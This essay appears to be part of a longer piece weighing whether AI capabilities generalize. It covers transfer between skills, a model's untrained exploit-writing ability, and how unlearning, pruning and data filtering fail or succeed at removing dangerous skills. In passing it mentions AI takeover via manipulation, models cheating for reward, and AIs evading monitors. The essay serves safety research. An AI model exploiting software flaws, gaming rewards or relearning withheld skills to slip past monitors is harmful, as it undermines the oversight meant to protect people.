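If governments could stop dangerous projects by agreement, AI might not have to do much. Yudkowsky thought in 2021 that such an agreement would take an effort on the scale of a world war. He argued that countries gave up chemical weapons fairly easily because people found them awful and nobody was making a fortune from them, and that neither is true of AI. Shulman agreed that an AI ban would be much harder, but pointed out that the most advanced chips all depended on one supply chain, which ran through the Dutch company ASML. He guessed that if ASML and its suppliers disappeared, the world couldn't replace them in two years but could in ten. Yudkowsky then conceded that controlling the chips might take only as much cooperation as the First World War, not the Second.

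Christiano thinks it is a mistake to look for one decisive act. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that aligned AIs could reduce the danger gradually. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous an unaligned AI would be, and use up the opportunities that such an AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

Christiano also expects AI to become useful for alignment research well before it is catastrophically dangerous. An AI can suggest ideas, notice their flaws and propose changes, and he thinks it will do each of these to a small degree long before it can double the pace of AI research. Once it can do that, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. People could use its work because, in almost every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. He grants that none of this eliminates the problem.

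Yudkowsky thinks alignment research is close to the worst job anyone could give an AI. He told Ngo that if developers could make a system safe enough to do it, they would be better off using it for some other pivotal act that required less of their alignment methods. He also expected developers to have little time, guessing in 2021 that less than five years would pass between AI at about the human level and AI that could destroy the world.

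Christiano and Yudkowsky may be imagining different kinds of help. Christiano's assistant could be valuable if it found a flaw in one experiment, which wouldn't require a detailed model of human psychology. Yudkowsky is thinking of an AI that solves a problem its makers were nowhere near solving. If alignment mostly needs a lot of competent work, limited assistants could do much of it, and point 8 would be true without being very alarming. If alignment needs ideas far beyond anything people have had so far, such assistants may not be enough.

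Each side can cite the Riemann proof as evidence. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, argues that superhuman research has arrived before broad autonomy in the real world. Snider calls this order lucky because the companies were training their models for both. On this view, an AI that can work through 175,000 Lean files might be able to do the same with the internals of neural networks. One commenter replied that this is excellent news only if alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis. If it is much harder, the same AI may greatly help build more powerful AIs long before it makes any lasting progress on alignment.

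Snider's own evidence also makes it hard to separate research ability from autonomy. Part of the case for trusting Claude is that people can leave it unsupervised on a computer for weeks at a time, which already makes it fairly autonomous. In mathematics, Alpöge and Claude could use Lean to check whether a step was valid, but alignment researchers have no program that can check whether a method will still work on an AI much smarter than the ones they tested it on.

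Christiano's hope also depends on people knowing roughly how capable their AIs are, so that they can use them while they are helpful and stop before they are dangerous. Yudkowsky says that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035, and Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050. If people are that far off about when an AI will become dangerous, they could go past the safe period without noticing.

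## Whether capabilities come apart in trained models

A developer who wanted an AI that is good at programming but bad at hacking could train it only on programming. This would fail if practice at programming also made it a better hacker, an effect called transfer. The developer could instead train the AI broadly and try to prevent it from learning to hack, or remove that skill afterward. That would work only if the skills are separable, meaning that a system can have one without the other. Skills can be separable even when transfer between them is strong. For example, knowing Spanish makes Italian much easier to learn, but a Spanish speaker who has never encountered Italian still can't speak it.

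### Does training one skill improve others?

In a 2026 reassessment of *AGI Ruin*, the pseudonymous forum user lc judged that point 8 had turned out wrong in the way that matters. AI companies spend billions of dollars on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries tasks and training adjusts it toward whatever earned reward. They use different practice environments for different skills. According to lc, when a company spends more on one skill, such as programming, the AI improves at it much faster than at everything else. Some of the improvement carries over to other skills, but lc thinks it is not enough to justify Yudkowsky's word "readily".

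The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) had made a similar argument the previous December. Whole companies existed to build environments that teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this work would be pointless if models were about to start learning on the job by themselves.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that Yudkowsky never claimed that an AI with one skill must have all the others, since an AI can obviously master only chess. Habryka gave point 8 the conditional reading, that an AI able to do enough useful work, such as alignment research or a pivotal act, will also be good at things its makers don't want. He added that programming is one of the skills we should worry about, because it helps people build more powerful AIs.

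lc answered that companies can train models on parts of alignment research, such as spotting when another model has cheated to earn its reward. Habryka thought models were still much worse at conceptual research than at programming, and he saw no good way to improve this except by making them better at everything.

They also disagreed about how far specialized training can go. Habryka said it can push a model slightly beyond the frontier in one field, but not far, and that models trained to be good programmers also become good lawyers. lc asked why companies don't just train on mathematics, then, since practice problems are easy to generate. Habryka guessed that the model would overfit to the peculiarities of its practice problems and eventually stop improving even at mathematics.

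Another commenter leaned toward lc's side. They had thought there was some chance that reinforcement learning would generalize as widely as early instruction-following training did, but they took OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 as evidence against this. They expected that training a model on more mathematics was still the best way to improve its mathematics. Habryka agreed. He thought the differences between models of the same generation depend on what each company trained for, while each new generation improves in all areas.

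Nobody in the exchange had measurements, though lc was sure that the companies did. Even if lc is right about the speeds, the difference may not matter much. If a year of practice raises an AI's programming score by 10 points and its hacking score by only 3, the AI still becomes a dangerous hacker after enough years. Weak transfer gives developers more time, but this helps them only if they stop before the slower skill becomes dangerous.

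Habryka's example of programmers and lawyers is also weak evidence. Companies train their models on legal work too, so the two skills could improve together simply because developers are working on both.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the current use of many reinforcement learning environments to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict a very large body of text. By his account, language models began to generalize only when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from all over the internet. He said the purpose of using many environments is likewise to get the model to generalize, not to teach it every possible skill. If he is right, broad training produces broad ability, but we can't infer from this what narrow training would produce.

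### Hacking skills that nobody trained for

A better test is whether a model becomes good at something its developer didn't train it to do. Anthropic announced such a case on April 7, 2026, when it gave a limited group of partners access to a language model called Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and write exploits, programs that use such flaws to attack a computer. Engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

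Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained the model to do this. They attributed its skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and said the same improvements made it better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them.

Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting software flaws than Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. In another test, on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten targets, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also found that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models.

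These results support point 8 better than anything in the exchange between lc and Habryka. But repairing software and breaking into it are about as closely related as driving red cars and driving blue ones, and the model's pretraining data presumably included a good deal about computer security. The results don't show that practice at programming makes an AI good at manipulating people, an ability that lc had said an AI would need for a takeover but wasn't learning from such practice.

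They also show that a model can temporarily be much better at one skill than at a related one. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Within weeks, it was clear that this was not a lasting limit on language models.

Anthropic has since tried to limit the hacking skills of some of its general models. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, it said it had experimented during training with ways to reduce those skills selectively. The model was worse at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the experiment worked.

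Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic deliberately withheld cybersecurity training from Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as it had from Opus 4.8, but that the model's hacking skills still improved along with its other abilities. In one set of tests, Opus 5 found flaws in 79.4 percent of cases, almost the same as the 80 percent for Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful model. But it produced working exploits for only 4 of the challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

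So withholding the training had no visible effect on the skill that defenders and attackers both need, but it may have limited the one that matters more to attackers. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, thinks the missing training explains part of the gap but suspects that model size also matters. He also judged that Opus 5 was closer to Mythos 5 on dangerous tasks than to its predecessor. Each generation therefore seems to get better at hacking, even without training aimed at it. Anthropic also thinks the security skills of Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, probably come from its general abilities.

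### Removing a skill after training

A dangerous skill can be missing from a model's behavior to different degrees. The model may have the skill but refuse to use it. The skill may seem to have been removed, so that ordinary tests don't detect it, but return after a little further training, in which case it was probably there all along. Or the model may never have acquired the skill and would have to learn it almost from the beginning. Only the last case counts clearly against point 8.

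Most attempts to remove skills from a finished model, known as unlearning, have been easy to reverse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier work and found that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could consistently undo existing methods. One explanation is that these methods train the model to suppress its knowledge but leave that knowledge mostly intact.

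A skill would be easier to remove if it were stored in one place in the network. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, looked for such places by pruning (deleting parts of a network). They took a small language model, deleted the parts that seemed least important for predicting Python code, and trained it further on Python. It did no better than a model from which they had deleted parts at random, so they evidently hadn't found a set of "Python neurons" they could keep while deleting the rest. They didn't test what else the pruned models could still do, so the experiment provides little evidence about how many unwanted skills survived.

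Researchers tested whether one skill could be removed without losing another in much smaller networks. They trained each network on two unrelated puzzles, then pruned it as heavily as they could without losing the first skill. The network could often still recover some skill at the second puzzle. But when they gave the network extra training before pruning that rewarded it for using fewer connections, the second skill disappeared and they couldn't recover it. So skills can be separated, at least in networks this simple.

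Michaud and colleagues also showed why a developer might need broad training to get a narrow skill. Their networks had to tell whether a string of ones and zeros contained an odd or even number of ones in certain positions. Four easy versions of the task each used a different group of 4 positions, and the hard version used all 16. Of 40 networks trained on both the easy and hard versions, 27 learned the hard one within 2 billion examples, while none of the 40 trained only on the hard version did. The likely reason is that a network can work out the answer for each group of 4 and then combine the four answers, which is far easier than learning all 16 positions at once.

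This shows that a skill can be almost impossible to learn on its own. But the extra training covered only parts of the hard task, and a network that learned all five versions was still useless for anything else. The researchers call the task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text.

They end by asking whether a model's abilities are a large collection of separate mechanisms or all come from a single algorithm, which is much like the question that divided Ngo and Yudkowsky. If the mechanisms are separate, developers should be able to move the ones they want into a smaller model. If there is a single algorithm, a narrow system as strong as a general one may be very hard to make.

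Another approach is to choose during training which part of the network will learn a skill. In a method called gradient routing, examples from a chosen domain change only that part, which the developer can delete later. The method might also handle mislabeled examples better, because the network could learn on its own to use the same part for similar material.

### Leaving knowledge out from the start

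Developers can also leave a subject out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. In another version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless.

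The researchers tested the models on questions about biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. In the harder form of the test, where the models couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one. They also resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

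In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered single tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's ability in biology, a closely related subject. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. The researchers then either stopped the model from learning to predict those tokens or replaced them with a blank marker.

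Replacing the tokens worked best. The largest model trained this way, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The model trained with replaced tokens scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse than normal on biology, and normally on other subjects. The filtered models gave some nonsensical answers to health questions, such as that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

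Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. At the largest size, the model with the medical tokens removed needed 13 times as much further training to catch up on medicine as a model treated with a leading unlearning method. It was easier to train to refuse medical questions, perhaps because it could detect that the subject was unfamiliar. Developers could therefore use refusal as a second layer of protection.

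These experiments are good evidence that a model can know one subject without knowing a neighboring one. That is enough to reject point 8 if it means that a model which learns biology will inevitably learn medicine.

### What a filter can't remove

Knowing about a subject is only part of being able to work in it. A locksmith who has never seen a particular lock can take one apart and find out how it opens. Removing that lock from every textbook would slow the locksmith down without reducing their skill. The conditional reading of point 8 is about AIs that have the methods to work out missing facts in the same way.

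O'Brien and colleagues found a simple version of this problem. Their filtered models could still make good use of a passage containing the answer to a question. The team also suspects that filtering works on precise knowledge from a small share of the training documents, but not on broad tendencies such as rudeness. General reasoning is even harder to isolate because a model can learn it from almost any text, and removing every example of careful reasoning would leave very little worth training on.

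Rathi and Radford note that their classifier finds text related to medical knowledge, which isn't quite the same as text that improves medical ability. They also warn that the benefits of filtering could shrink again in much larger models. Such a model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses, or from examples it finds with a search tool. GPT-2 is a mild precedent, since it learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Neither team's models could carry out research on their own, so the experiments don't show how well a much more capable AI would fill in what its developers left out of its training data.

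Still, nobody can work out every missing fact by thinking alone. Biologists often learn how an organism behaves by running experiments, and an AI without their results would have to find them or get a laboratory to repeat the work. Either would take time and give people a chance to notice. Rathi and Radford add that an AI without the relevant knowledge would have to reason at length about the forbidden subject, which would give a monitoring program much more to detect.

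Relearning can also be expensive, even when computing power is cheap. The documents and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost their creators more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. An amateur who downloads a filtered model to make a weapon might well give up. This protection is worth having whether or not Yudkowsky is right, but it would do much less to stop an AI that could read the scientific literature and plan its own experiments.

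Filtering also works only when the useful job doesn't require the dangerous knowledge. Someone can be a good biologist without knowing how to treat patients. But a programmer who fixes security flaws has to understand how attackers exploit them, and an AI can't design molecular machines without knowing chemistry. For knowledge with both good and bad uses, Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and giving trusted users a complete one. This would make the public safer, but the complete model would still have all the dangerous capabilities.
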